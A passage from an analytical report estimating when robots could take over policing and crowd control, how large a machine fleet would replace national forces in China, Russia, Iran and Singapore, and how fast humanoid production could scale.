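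Brackets don't pull away as a person might, and each is almost identical to the next. Rivière and Denain call transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without extensive retraining, the main bottleneck in robotics. They warn against assuming that a robot has this ability unless a test shows it. Parada (2026) also wrote, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, that most robots cannot adapt to unpredictable environments, but Parada had a reason to stress the problem because he was introducing a product meant to solve it.

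Factories can also tolerate slow robots. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, and a warehouse robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day. An officer making an arrest has to react within a fraction of a second. 机器之心 reports that when GPT-6 Astra sent commands directly to a walking quadruped 50 times a second, its reasoning was too slow and the attempt lasted only five seconds. Engineers can get around this by letting the large model choose what to do while a smaller, specially trained controller handles balance and movement. In tests that predate the autumn models, Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised such a controller. A controller for restraining people would need training data from people who struggle, which warehouses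 do not produce.

The biggest difference between a factory and a riot is that people in a hostile crowd try to make the robot fail. The 4% of failures in a factory happen more or less by chance, but protesters would look for whatever causes them and repeat it. Robots running the same software would probably share the same weakness. The state could correct it across the whole fleet with one update, but perhaps not within the few days that decide an uprising. A 96% success rate without interference is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of performance in a riot.

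### How soon robots could close the gap

The case for rapid progress rests on results from autumn 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems by their odds of outscoring one another on the same test. For two years, the leading system's odds of outscoring π0, the best system of October 2024, doubled about every five months. Since September they have doubled about every five weeks, and general-purpose language models now hold the top two places. In one test with real robots, the leading language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each success takes about 30 minutes, including the time spent on failed attempts.

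Playground projects that, if the recent pace continues, the top system would complete nine in ten of these tasks within a year, taking about three minutes for each. At the slower two-year pace, it would complete about a quarter. The faster projection relies on less than three months of data, and much of the gain came from two models that appeared within about a week of each other. If the faster projection is right, robots might be able to open doors, search rooms and go through bags by late 2027. That would be little evidence that they could make arrests, because a system that needs three minutes for a task cannot hold a person who is trying to get away.

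Some robotics experts have been too pessimistic about what robots can do. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a difficult set of robot tasks says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected tasks such as inserting a key to require a sense of touch, but a model learned from recordings of people remotely operating a robot through each task hundreds of times. A state could likewise record remotely operated robots arresting paid volunteers or real detainees. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, names slow responses and doubtful reliability as the main limits of robots run by language models, though its author suspects that both can be overcome.

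未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI intends to demonstrate a humanoid in 2027 and that the chipmaker Nvidia will release a robot with a partner in the first quarter of that year. A successful demonstration would not show that police could use such a robot, because it could still fail too often for daily work. The article also reports that most participants at IROS 2026, a robotics conference, expected general models and specialised robot models to share the work.

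Sceptics think the hard problems in robotics are physical. In an article quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, an undated forum post, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks says, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." The success of language models in Playground's ranking counts against the strongest version of this view. But robots still fail most often at tasks that involve contact, force and flexible materials, as we would expect if the hard problems were physical.

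Older forecasts put the most demanding abilities decades away. The Metaculus question *When will robots win a game of association football* (2023) collects forecasts of when robots will beat professional human players. In early 2025 the median answer was 2048, with the middle half between 2039 and 2063, but only nine people had made a forecast, all before the recent gains. Football is a useful comparison because the humans oppose the robots. A team that could beat professionals could also chase down almost any protester and stay upright when pushed. Police robots could manage with less athletic ability, since most people are not professional athletes and several robots can surround one person, but they would need much better hands than football robots. In a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, AI researchers collectively gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming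 people in every occupation by 2116. That would include policing, but a state could automate most enforcement long before machines outperform people in every occupation.

Given the recent results, robots will probably be able to handle ordinary objects in unfamiliar rooms in less than a decade. Physically restraining people could take considerably longer, because robots have weak hands and slow reactions, and the person can fight back. Progress on household tasks may not carry over to restraint. A reasonable guess is that robots will be able to search rooms and belongings by the end of the 2020s and arrest people who resist at some point in the 2030s. A breakthrough in fast control could make such arrests possible several years earlier.

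The table ranks the functions by how soon machines could do most of the work without people on site. States may deploy the machines in a different order, since a patrol robot that gives directions is easier to justify to the public than an armed drone.

| Likely order | Function | What machines can do in late 2026 | Main missing ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watching | Identify people and offences, and sort large numbers of suspects | Judging whom to suspect |
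| 2 | Using lethal force | Find and attack military targets without an operator | Telling targets from bystanders |
| 3 | Patrolling | Follow preset routes and give warnings | Recovering from attack |
| 4 | Guarding | Watch an entrance, raise an alarm and fire if armed | Endurance, and blocking people without killing them |
| 5 | Detaining | Lock doors, monitor cells and deliver supplies | Handling prisoners who are ill or violent |
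| 6 | Dispersing crowds | Drop tear gas from the air | Pushing people back and staying upright |
| 7 | Holding territory | Carry supplies, lay mines and threaten from a distance | Staying in place for weeks and controlling who passes |
| 8 | Searching | Handle some rigid objects and, occasionally, cloth | Dexterity with clothing and belongings |
| 9 | Arresting | Force a surrender by threatening to kill | Restraining someone who resists without seriously injuring them |

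## How many machines would replace a national force

Under rough assumptions, replacing a force of one million people would take 250,000 to 800,000 machines for routine work and 625,000 to 2 million for an uprising. These are order-of-magnitude estimates. No police force or army has tested how many robots it takes to replace a given number of people.

### The size of real forces

The United Nations' *International Statistics on Crime and Justice*, with data up to 2006, gives a worldwide median of 303 police officers per 100,000 people. Regional medians range from 187 in Africa to 436 in the Near and Middle East, and a few small, rich states have far more, including Kuwait with 1,065 and Bahrain with 1,867. The counts are hard to compare because some countries include border guards, tax police or cadets and others do not.

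Newer European figures are similar. The European Union averaged 341 police officers per 100,000 people over 2020 to 2022, according to Wahl's *Eurostat Statistics on Prisons in 2022*. Eurostat's *Police, court and prison personnel statistics* (2025) reports 1.54 million police officers in 2023 and about 265,000 employees in adult prisons. Replacing prison staff as well as police could therefore make a fleet about a sixth larger.

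China does not make its police numbers easy to find. *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei, 2024) estimates that the country has 60,000 to 100,000 domestic secret police, or 3% to 5% of all officers, which implies a total of about 2 million. Written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) gives the same total for 2011, so Pei's figure may be an old one carried forward. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan* gives an estimate for 2017 of 212 per 100,000 people, or about 3 million in total, but this includes assistant police and other security jobs. Many of these assistants are low-paid contract workers whom cities hire and release as needed (China Kennisnetwerk, 2024).

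China's People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under military command, has more than 500,000 members, according to *Waging War without Disruption* (Rinaldi, 2025). The International Institute for Strategic Studies puts the country's military reserves at 510,000 and its active armed forces at just over 2 million, figures that War on the Rocks calls "educated guesses".

Figures for Russia are rougher. Its Interior Ministry had an authorised strength of about 900,000 in the early 2020s, though many posts were vacant. Common estimates put the National Guard, which handles riots, at about 340,000 and the military reserve at 1.5 to 2 million, few of whom train regularly.

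Analysts cited in Gulf News' *Iran protests* estimate that Iran's Revolutionary Guards number 150,000 to 200,000, including naval and aerospace units that do little policing. The Insider puts the Guards and the Basij together at close to a million, which leaves about 800,000 for the Basij, many of them part-time. With about 90 million people, Iran would also have roughly 270,000 police at the worldwide median rate.

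According to its Ministry of Law, Singapore has about 10,000 regular police officers, or 170 per 100,000 people, compared with 360 per 100,000 in Hong Kong and 450 in London. Singapore can also call on conscripts and a military reserve of about 250,000, so its regular officers are only part of the force it could put on the streets.

| State | Police | Paramilitary force | Reserves or volunteers | Period |
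|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 million | 500,000 | 510,000 | 2024–2025 |
| Russia | 900,000 | 340,000 | 1.5–2 million | Early 2020s |
| Iran | 270,000 (from the world median) | 150,000–200,000 | 800,000 | 2026 |
| Singapore | 10,000 | Not counted separately | 250,000 | 2024 |

### Quinlivan's rule of thumb

These forces keep order on ordinary days. For a country in turmoil, military planners often use a rule of about 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. The rule goes back to *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), a paper on foreign interventions by James Quinlivan of the research organisation RAND. Quinlivan argued that most troops in such operations protect and control the population instead of chasing guerrillas, so the number needed depends on the size of the population, not the number of fighters.

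Quinlivan illustrated this with past cases, counting soldiers and police together:

- One to four per 1,000: the United States had 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people, and the American force that policed its zone of occupied Germany had about 2.2.
- Four to ten: India used 5.7 per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab, and the United States used 6.6 in the Dominican Republic in 1965.
- More than ten: Britain used about 20 per 1,000 in both Malaya and Northern Ireland.

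The top figure later entered American doctrine. A field manual quoted by the U.S. Army recommends 20 to 25 per 1,000 for counterinsurgency and states that many consider 20 the minimum.

The evidence for such a precise number is thin. Quinlivan called the cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and wrote that enough troops do not guarantee success. Both cases with a ratio of 20 were British campaigns, and the one in Northern Ireland lasted more than 25 years. The ratio also depends on who counts as part of the force. Including Malaya's Home Guard of 210,000, not all of whom were armed or active, raises its ratio from 20 to 58. There was still little historical data in 2005, a year before the manual came out, according to IDA, an American defence research institute that later studied 41 counterinsurgency campaigns.

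The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations and found that outcomes closely followed the ratio of government forces to insurgents, the measure Quinlivan had rejected. Governments with more than ten times as many fighters as the insurgents nearly always won, although some won with a much lower ratio.

Neither measure was designed for a government facing unarmed crowds of its own citizens. At 20 enforcers per 1,000 residents, Iran would need 1.8 million. The Insider's estimate of 50,000 participants in the January 2026 crackdown comes to 0.6 per 1,000. The two numbers are not fully comparable, since Quinlivan counted whole forces, including off-duty members. Still, the gap suggests 20 per 1,000 is a high estimate, even for a ruler who wants lasting control of a whole country.

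### The fleet formula

A force of one million people never has a million people at work. Someone with a 40-hour week is on duty for 24% of the week's 168 hours, and leave, training and illness bring that closer to a fifth. Machines can work longer hours, but they need charging and repair, and each may do less than a person would in the same time. The fleet size N is therefore:

N = F × s ÷ (a × p)

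- F is the number of people in the force.
- s is the share of them on duty at any moment.
- a is availability, the fraction of time a machine is fit for duty and not charging, under repair or in transit.
- p is performance, the amount of work a machine does in an hour compared with a person.

If a national force has one million people and a fifth of them are on duty at any time, machines have to do the work of 200,000 people. If each machine does half as much as a person, the state needs 400,000 on duty. If each is also available only half the time, it needs 800,000 in total. If each machine did as much as a person and was available 80% of the time, 250,000 would be enough.

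Both machine inputs are assumptions, though robots already in use give some idea of availability, meaning the share of the day a machine works. Availability is 0.33 to 0.46 for Hangzhou's traffic robots, though their hours may reflect traffic more than any technical limit. It is 0.83 for a warehouse robot that works 20 hours a day.

Performance (p) is harder to estimate. If robots take three to ten times as long as people, as Rivière and Denain found, p is between 0.1 and 0.33. If p is 0.2 and machines are available half the time, the routine fleet grows to 2 million. For a task that machines cannot do, p is zero and no fleet is large enough.

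### Why an uprising needs a larger fleet

In an emergency, a government can cancel leave and put everyone on 12-hour shifts, seven days a week. This puts half the force on duty at any time, instead of a fifth. To match that, the fleet in the example would have to grow from 800,000 to 2 million machines under the cautious assumptions, or from 250,000 to 625,000 under the optimistic ones.

A robot force has less spare capacity than a human one, because off-duty robots are usually charging or broken, whereas off-duty officers are often at home and can come in. Postponing maintenance might raise availability from 0.5 to 0.7 for a few days. The routine fleet of 800,000 would then do the work of 280,000 people, short of the 500,000 needed for the uprising.

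Iran shows how much the need for enforcers can vary. Protests in 2017 and 2018 spread to more than 86 cities, and the police suppressed them without the Basij or the Revolutionary Guards, according to Brandeis University.

According to the NESA Center's *Institutional Attrition and Coercive Resilience* (2026), the uprising that began in Iran in December 2025 reached more than 400 cities in all 31 provinces, and the government then relied on foreign Shia militias to supplement the Basij. A fleet of machines sized for the first wave of protests would have been far too small for the second.

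The machines' advantage grows the longer a crisis lasts, because people cannot keep up 12-hour shifts for long. A state can also store extra machines between crises without paying wages, though batteries age and software needs updating. A ruler who expects an uprising once in ten years might therefore keep a small patrol fleet and a large reserve in warehouses.

### Concentrating on the capital

Few governments would need to cover the whole country at once. Quinlivan warned that an intervening force quickly loses credibility unless it brings the capital under visible control, and the same probably applies to a government facing an uprising. Capitals hold only part of the population. In 1993, Bogotá had 15% of Colombia's people and Havana had 20% of Cuba's.

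Tehran has about 9 million people. Even at Quinlivan's high ratio of 20 per 1,000, controlling it would take 180,000 enforcers. If half of them are on duty at any time, the formula gives 112,500 to 360,000 machines, a tenth of the number needed for all of Iran at the same ratio.

China already arranges its human forces this way. Rinaldi reports that the Beijing contingent of the People's Armed Police is the largest in the country, with 14 detachments for guard duty and patrols and four mobile detachments. Another mobile force is based in Shijiazhuang, close enough to reinforce the capital. Robots could travel by train too, but they would need chargers, spare parts and technicians wherever they went. Moving them also helps less when unrest breaks out in hundreds of cities on the same night.

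### Losses and spares

Availability accounts for ordinary breakdowns, but not for machines that protesters destroy or capture. If a fleet loses a fraction l of its machines each day, a state that wants N machines left after t days has to start with N ÷ (1 − l)ᵗ. At a loss of 2% a day over five weeks, it would have to start with about twice as many machines as it wants left. The optimistic estimate of 625,000 machines for an uprising would rise to almost 1.3 million, unless factories or repair shops could replace the losses in time.

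Depots are another weak point. ACLED, which collects data on conflicts, recorded more than 100 events in which strikes hit Iranian police facilities during the 2026 war, and more than 70 involving Basij facilities. Officers who lose their station can meet in a school or a mosque, but robots need a building with enough electricity to charge them. Even protesters without missiles could cut the power. Spreading the fleet over many small depots would reduce this risk but require more staff and spare parts.

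### Cameras and drones

Fixed cameras could do some of the work instead of ground robots. If watching takes up 30% of a force's hours and cameras can do all of it, the routine fleet falls from 800,000 robots to 560,000. According to China Kennisnetwerk, Chinese police are investing in systems meant to alert them when people of interest gather in the same hotel or buy a train ticket to Beijing, but little is known about how well these systems work.

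Pei doubts that cameras can replace many people. Targets can wear masks, switch off their phones or turn up the television, and Pei argues that only manpower can fill the gaps. China has one secret police officer for every 14,000 to 23,000 people, while East Germany's Stasi had one full-time employee for every 165. Pei attributes much of the Chinese system's reach to ordinary police officers and informants, who do most of the routine watching, rather than to better technology.

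Aerial drones can cover more ground than an officer on foot, but they spend much of their time charging. Suppose a drone flies for 30 minutes, charges for 90 and can watch the same area as four officers. Its availability is 0.25 and its performance is 4, so the state needs one drone for each officer on watch. Swapping batteries instead of waiting for them to charge would reduce that number. Drones would not reduce the number of machines needed to block a street or hold a building.

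### Estimates for four states

The table applies the formula to police and paramilitary forces, excluding reserves and volunteers. The lower figure in each range is based on an assumed availability of 0.8 and performance of 1.0, and the higher figure on 0.5 for both.

| State | People in the force | Machines for routine work | Machines for an uprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5 million | 625,000–2 million | 1.6–5 million |
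| Russia | 1.24 million | 310,000–990,000 | 780,000–2.5 million |
| Iran | 445,000 | 110,000–360,000 | 280,000–890,000 |
| Singapore | 10,000 | 2,500–8,000 | 6,300–20,000 |

A government that needs machines to supply only part of its coercive capacity could manage with a corresponding part of these fleets.

The estimates depend heavily on the force chosen. Adding the Basij would nearly triple Iran's figures, and adding China's active armed forces and reserves would double China's. If Singapore had as many police per person as Bahrain, it would need more than ten times as many machines. The figures could also be too high, because police do more than control dissent. Chinese police also issue identity cards and manage traffic, and local leaders can call in the People's Armed Police when a riot becomes too large. Replacing only the People's Armed Police during an uprising would take about 310,000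 to 1 million machines.

Across the values in the table, the share of people on duty has the largest effect on fleet size. Raising it from a fifth to a half multiplies the fleet by 2.5, while switching between the two values for performance changes it by a factor of 2, and between those for availability by a factor of 1.6. But performance is the least certain input. If a robot did only a tenth as much work per hour as a person and were available half the time, China would need 25 million robots in an uprising, five times the highest figure in the table.

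## How fast those machines could be built

By most counts, factories worldwide will ship too few humanoid robots in 2026 to replace Iran's police and paramilitary forces, even on ordinary days. Output is growing quickly, though, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Once a robot can do the work, a state that makes its own could probably build a national fleet in about four years if it took a large share of production. Ordinary purchasing would take much longer.

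### Current output

Estimates of the number of humanoid robots made in 2025 range from about 13,000 to more than 20,000. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 shipments, as Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*. Its competitor IDC counted nearly 18,000.

The firms count different things. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) gives the highest figure, but it counts robots produced, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) counts robots installed. Even one company's totals can differ widely depending on what is counted. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree made more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 but delivered about 5,500, according to Shen's *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments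 topped 5,500, beating forecasts*. Unitree also leaves out robots on wheels, which IDC includes because its definition covers any machine in "human-like or semi-human form", according to Tarre's *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (2026).

The counts for the first half of 2026 are even further apart. Smart Analytics Global, a market research firm, estimated 19,100 shipments (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026), while Counterpoint Research (2026) put the total above 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and another Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

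The highest claim, 40,000, is hard to reconcile with company figures. By Counterpoint's count, the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped about 16,700 between them, and third-placed Galbot shipped about 1,100. Companies smaller than Galbot would have had to ship more than 22,000 to make up the difference. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing its nine-month total above 38,000 (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year will end at about 54,000.

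Nearly all of these robots are Chinese. SAG put China's share of shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 97%, and Chinese customers bought more than 85% of all the robots shipped. Estimates of China's share of output in 2025 range from 85% to 95%. MERICS, a German research institute on China, estimates that the country made 12,800 humanoids that year, compared with 556,000 industrial robots. MERICS also quotes an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

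Few of the humanoids do useful work. Interact Analysis found that only about 10% of those built in 2025 went into real-world applications. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and training-data collection in the first half of 2026, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. But SAG classed more than 70% as industrial or commercial, perhaps because it treats robots rented for shows as commercial.

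Quadrupeds have a longer record, but the counts disagree here too. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that factories made 81,000 in 2025. Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* implies about 36,600. Unitree's sales fit the lower figure better. The company sold 33,294 quadrupeds from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Denain and Rivière give Unitree about 40% of the market, which would mean about 32,000 sales in 2025 and almost none in the two years before. Smart Analytics Global gives it 67%, which implies about 24,500 sales in 2025. That is consistent with the 17,946 that Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports for the first nine months of the year.

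Aerial drones are far more plentiful. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16 million in 2025, along with 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. None of these counts lists military ground robots separately, and even a large army programme would barely change the wheeled-robot total.

### Forecasts and the people who make them

Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting China to ship 14,000 humanoids that year. The bank raised this forecast to 28,000 in January and to 50,000 in June, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026). It also raised its forecast for 2030 from 262,000 to 446,000. These figures cover only sales to outside customers, not prototypes or robots that manufacturers use themselves.

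Global forecasts are similar. SAG expects almost 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts more than 510,000 in 2030. Unitree alone plans to be making 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds a year within about five years, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026).

Most of these forecasters stand to gain something from high forecasts. Market research firms sell reports to the industry they describe. Banks earn money when clients trade shares, and alongside its June forecast Morgan Stanley recommended Leaderdrive, a Chinese maker of robot parts, and raised its target share price from 269 to 464 yuan. Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) likewise suggested that component makers might be the best investments.

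Yet past forecasts have mostly been too low. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (July 2024) predicted 38,000 shipments in 2030. The industry passed that level in the first nine months of 2026, by Counterpoint's count. Omdia now expects more than a million "advanced robots" a year by the early 2030s, though that category may include more than humanoids. In February 2024, Goldman Sachs quadrupled its forecast for 2035 to 1.4 million. Its forecast for 2030 was just over 250,000, about half of what SAG and IDC now expect.

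Forecasts have been revised upward repeatedly, but they may not keep rising. Much of the demand so far comes from laboratories, performers and state-backed pilot projects, and SAG thinks that purchases for exploration and testing are close to a ceiling. Chan notes that China's government warned of a bubble in 2025. Interact Analysis, the most cautious forecaster, expects no large-scale commercial take-off until after 2032, and just over 700,000 shipments for real-world use in 2035. Other forecasters expect annual output of all humanoids, whatever their use, to reach about that number soon after 2030.

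### Epoch AI's study of robot production

Denain and Rivière estimate how fast factories could increase robot production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, whereas market forecasts estimate what customers will buy. They assume that human managers and workers run the expansion, so their estimates exclude robots that build other robots.

The study's projections start with production trends from 2022 to 2025. Extending these trends to 2031 gives very large numbers, but the study's figures for that year are easy to misread as annual output. The table compares those figures with two calculations based on the study's starting points and doubling times.

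| Machine | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Yearly output in 2031 | All units ever built by end of 2031 | Study's 2031 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 66 million | 87 million | 75 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 12 million | 21 million | 24 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 73 million | 326 million | 312 million |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 108 million | 603 million | 593 million |

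For drones and wheeled robots, the study's numbers match the total ever built, not the output of a single year. They also overstate how many machines would be in service, since many would have broken by then. The difference between total and yearly output matters less for humanoids, because if output doubled every six months, three quarters of all humanoids ever built would date from the last year. Denain and Rivière regard the humanoid trend as unreliable. It started from very few robots, and most buyers so far have wanted them for research or publicity.

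The study also examines how production grew when war suddenly raised demand. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier level. Quadruped output already grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a similar shock would raise this to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, doubling output every five to eight months.

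The extremes fall outside that range. American synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, while annual growth in world production of first-person-view drones, the small piloted aircraft common in Ukraine, rose only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold. Drones are the closest case to modern robotics, and they suggest that growth could disappoint even when an army urgently wants the product. But Denain and Rivière also point out that small workshops without purpose-built factories raised output to more than 2 million drones a year.

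### Factories and gears

Humanoids and quadrupeds need factories. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think building a factory in six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. A new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more, though converting an existing American car plant can take six to ten months. Until the new or converted plants start production, a government could buy only what existing lines produce.

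The number of factories needed looks manageable, but the estimate relies on a weak assumption about how many robots they could make per square foot. Agility Robotics, an American company, has a 70,000-square-foot plant with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume that it will reach 60% of this, or about 0.09 robots per square foot. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. Agility's plant currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, less than a tenth of the output they assume.

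Gears are the tighter limit. Electric motors spin fast but produce little turning force, so most robot joints need a reducer, a set of precision gears that trades speed for force. Denain and Rivière assume that a fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers for joints that bear weight and four cycloidal reducers for joints such as elbows. The world makes about 3 million of the first type a year and 2 million of the second. Both figures lead to the same ceiling:

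3 million ÷ 6 = 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

The equivalent limit for quadrupeds is 750,000. Both limits assume that every reducer goes into that one kind of robot, so the practical limits are lower. On the same assumptions, the roughly 54,000 humanoids of 2026 would use about a tenth of the planetary reducers. Cameras, batteries and bearings are much less scarce.

Suppliers can expand. Reducers must be made very precisely, but they don't need clean rooms as computer chips do. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, which would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. With a shock, they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible. Goldman Sachs said in 2024 that a shortage of the high-precision grinding machines needed to make some robot parts could limit expansion.

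This bottleneck could matter more for police robots than for most others. The simple humanoid in the study lacks very dexterous hands. Warehouse work may not require them, but searching and handcuffing people probably would. Each hand in Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motorised units that move a joint). Denain and Rivière estimate that hands this complex could at least triple the number of reducers each robot needs, in which case the same supply would make at most a third as many robots.

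The study combines these limits to estimate the annual production rate at the end of 2030 if the demand shock comes at the end of 2027.

| Machine | Clearly achievable | Possible with aggressive expansion | At or beyond the likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

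The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million that the wartime comparisons alone would give, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. The quadruped figures may be somewhat high. If SAG is right about 2025, the starting point should be less than half as large, which would delay production by about a year at the current pace of growth.

### Converting car factories

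Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reaches a much higher number. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from the world's 90 million new cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, they weigh 135 billion kg. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, and Todd assumes that robot production would be half as efficient by weight:

135 billion kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

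Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it could happen in under five years, since car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. He offers it as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers who know manufacturing to correct it.

Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. Most of a car's weight is in large, simple parts such as body panels, while an 80 kg humanoid contains dozens of motors, gears and sensors. Comparing factories by floor space gives a much lower estimate. Denain and Rivière found that car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, almost the same as their estimate of 0.09 for humanoids. At that rate, a converted plant would make roughly one robot for each car it used to make, and converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure.

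Reducers would limit production much sooner. At six planetary reducers each, 840 million humanoids would need 5 billion reducers, about 1,700 times current output. Denain and Rivière treat a 30-fold expansion as the top of the plausible range, and even that would support only 15 million humanoids. Conversion time is a smaller problem, because converting one plant takes less than a year and companies could convert many at once.

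Todd acknowledges that a particular part could become the bottleneck. He describes a slower path in which car factories prove unsuitable and output only doubles every year, so that going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes 17 years. He thinks advanced AI could shorten this. For internal security, the important question is how soon output reaches the first few million. The difference between 80 million and a billion hardly matters, because either would be many times larger than any national fleet.

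### How many robots a government could get

SAG's forecasts of 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030 imply growth of about 70% a year. Adding up the five years gives the total built:

60,000 + 102,000 + 173,000 + 294,000 + 500,000 ≈ 1.13 million

The total of 1.13 million includes robots that would have worn out. If robots last three years in heavy use, as Todd assumes, only about 970,000 would still work at the end of 2030. The next table compares the full 1.13 million with the fleets estimated earlier for four states.

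| State | Share of all humanoids built in 2026–2030, for routine work | Share for an uprising |
|---|---|---|
| China | 55–177% | 142–443% |
| Russia | 27–88% | 69–221% |
| Iran | 10–32% | 25–79% |
| Singapore | 0.2–0.7% | 0.6–1.8% |

Even if China's government took every humanoid robot built worldwide over five years, it would not have enough to replace its police and paramilitary forces in an uprising. Singapore would need less than 2% of those robots to replace its own forces.

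Quadrupeds and drones would also help. SAG expects combined shipments of humanoids and quadrupeds to reach 810,000 in 2030, about 310,000 of them quadrupeds. Steady growth to that level from 2025 would add almost 800,000 quadrupeds over the five years, which would be useful for patrols but not for arrests. The supply of drones would not be a constraint. If each drone flew a quarter of the time, China could keep one in the air for every officer on duty during an uprising with about 5 million drones, a third of one year's world output.

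In peacetime, security forces would compete with factories, shops and laboratories for robots. If police and paramilitary buyers worldwide took 5% of the total (a guess, since nobody publishes their share), they would have about 56,000 humanoids by the end of 2030. That is half the smallest fleet that would cover routine work in Iran. China's government has more influence over the market than a 5% share suggests. Chan cites Morgan Stanley's finding that state-owned enterprises placed many of China's humanoid orders in 2025, which were worth more than 2 billion yuan. The state could requisition those robots in a crisis, but a machine trained to inspect a power plant would need new software and testing before it could control a street.

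A state could take far more in a crash programme. If China took half of the world's humanoids in 2029 and 2030, which is conceivable because it makes nearly all of them, it would get about 400,000 on SAG's forecast. That is still short of the 625,000 it needs for routine work on optimistic assumptions, so the government would have to expand production as well as divert robots from other customers. At the rates that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a demand shock, half of one year's output would be 750,000 to 1.5 million humanoids. Two years at those rates would meet the lower estimate of what China would need in an uprising, but only the top of the range would come close to 3 million.

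The study's scenario requires a robot that can replace human workers by the end of 2027. Robots that can arrest people who resist will probably come later, so the study is more useful here for estimating the delay between a capable robot and a large fleet. Reaching production in the millions takes about three years, and accumulating a fleet takes perhaps another year or two. If a robot that could make arrests appeared in 2033, a large state with its own industry might have enough of them by 2037 or 2038. It would take less time if civilian demand had already paid for the factories and gears. At 70% growth a year, the world would be making 2.5 million humanoids a year by 2033, and a government might only have to buy them with different hands and software.

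States without a robot industry would be limited by what foreign suppliers are willing to sell them. An uprising fleet for Iran would take between a quarter and four fifths of all the humanoids built in the five years to 2030. Nearly all of them would come from Chinese factories, so Beijing would in effect decide whether Iran could have such a fleet. Trade controls already affect this market. TechRepublic reports that the United States now generally withholds the authorisation needed to import or sell new foreign-made advanced robots there. A small, rich state could probably obtain a few thousand robots despite such barriers, but a large importer would need its supplier's consent for years, including for spare parts.

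## How fast their cost is falling

Building more robots also makes each one cheaper, though nobody knows by how much. The cheapest humanoids sell for about $4,300, but they are small and weak, and a machine able to do a riot officer's work would cost far more. A rich state could probably still afford such machines soon after they existed, but cost is likely to remain an obstacle for poor states well into the 2030s.

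### Wright's law

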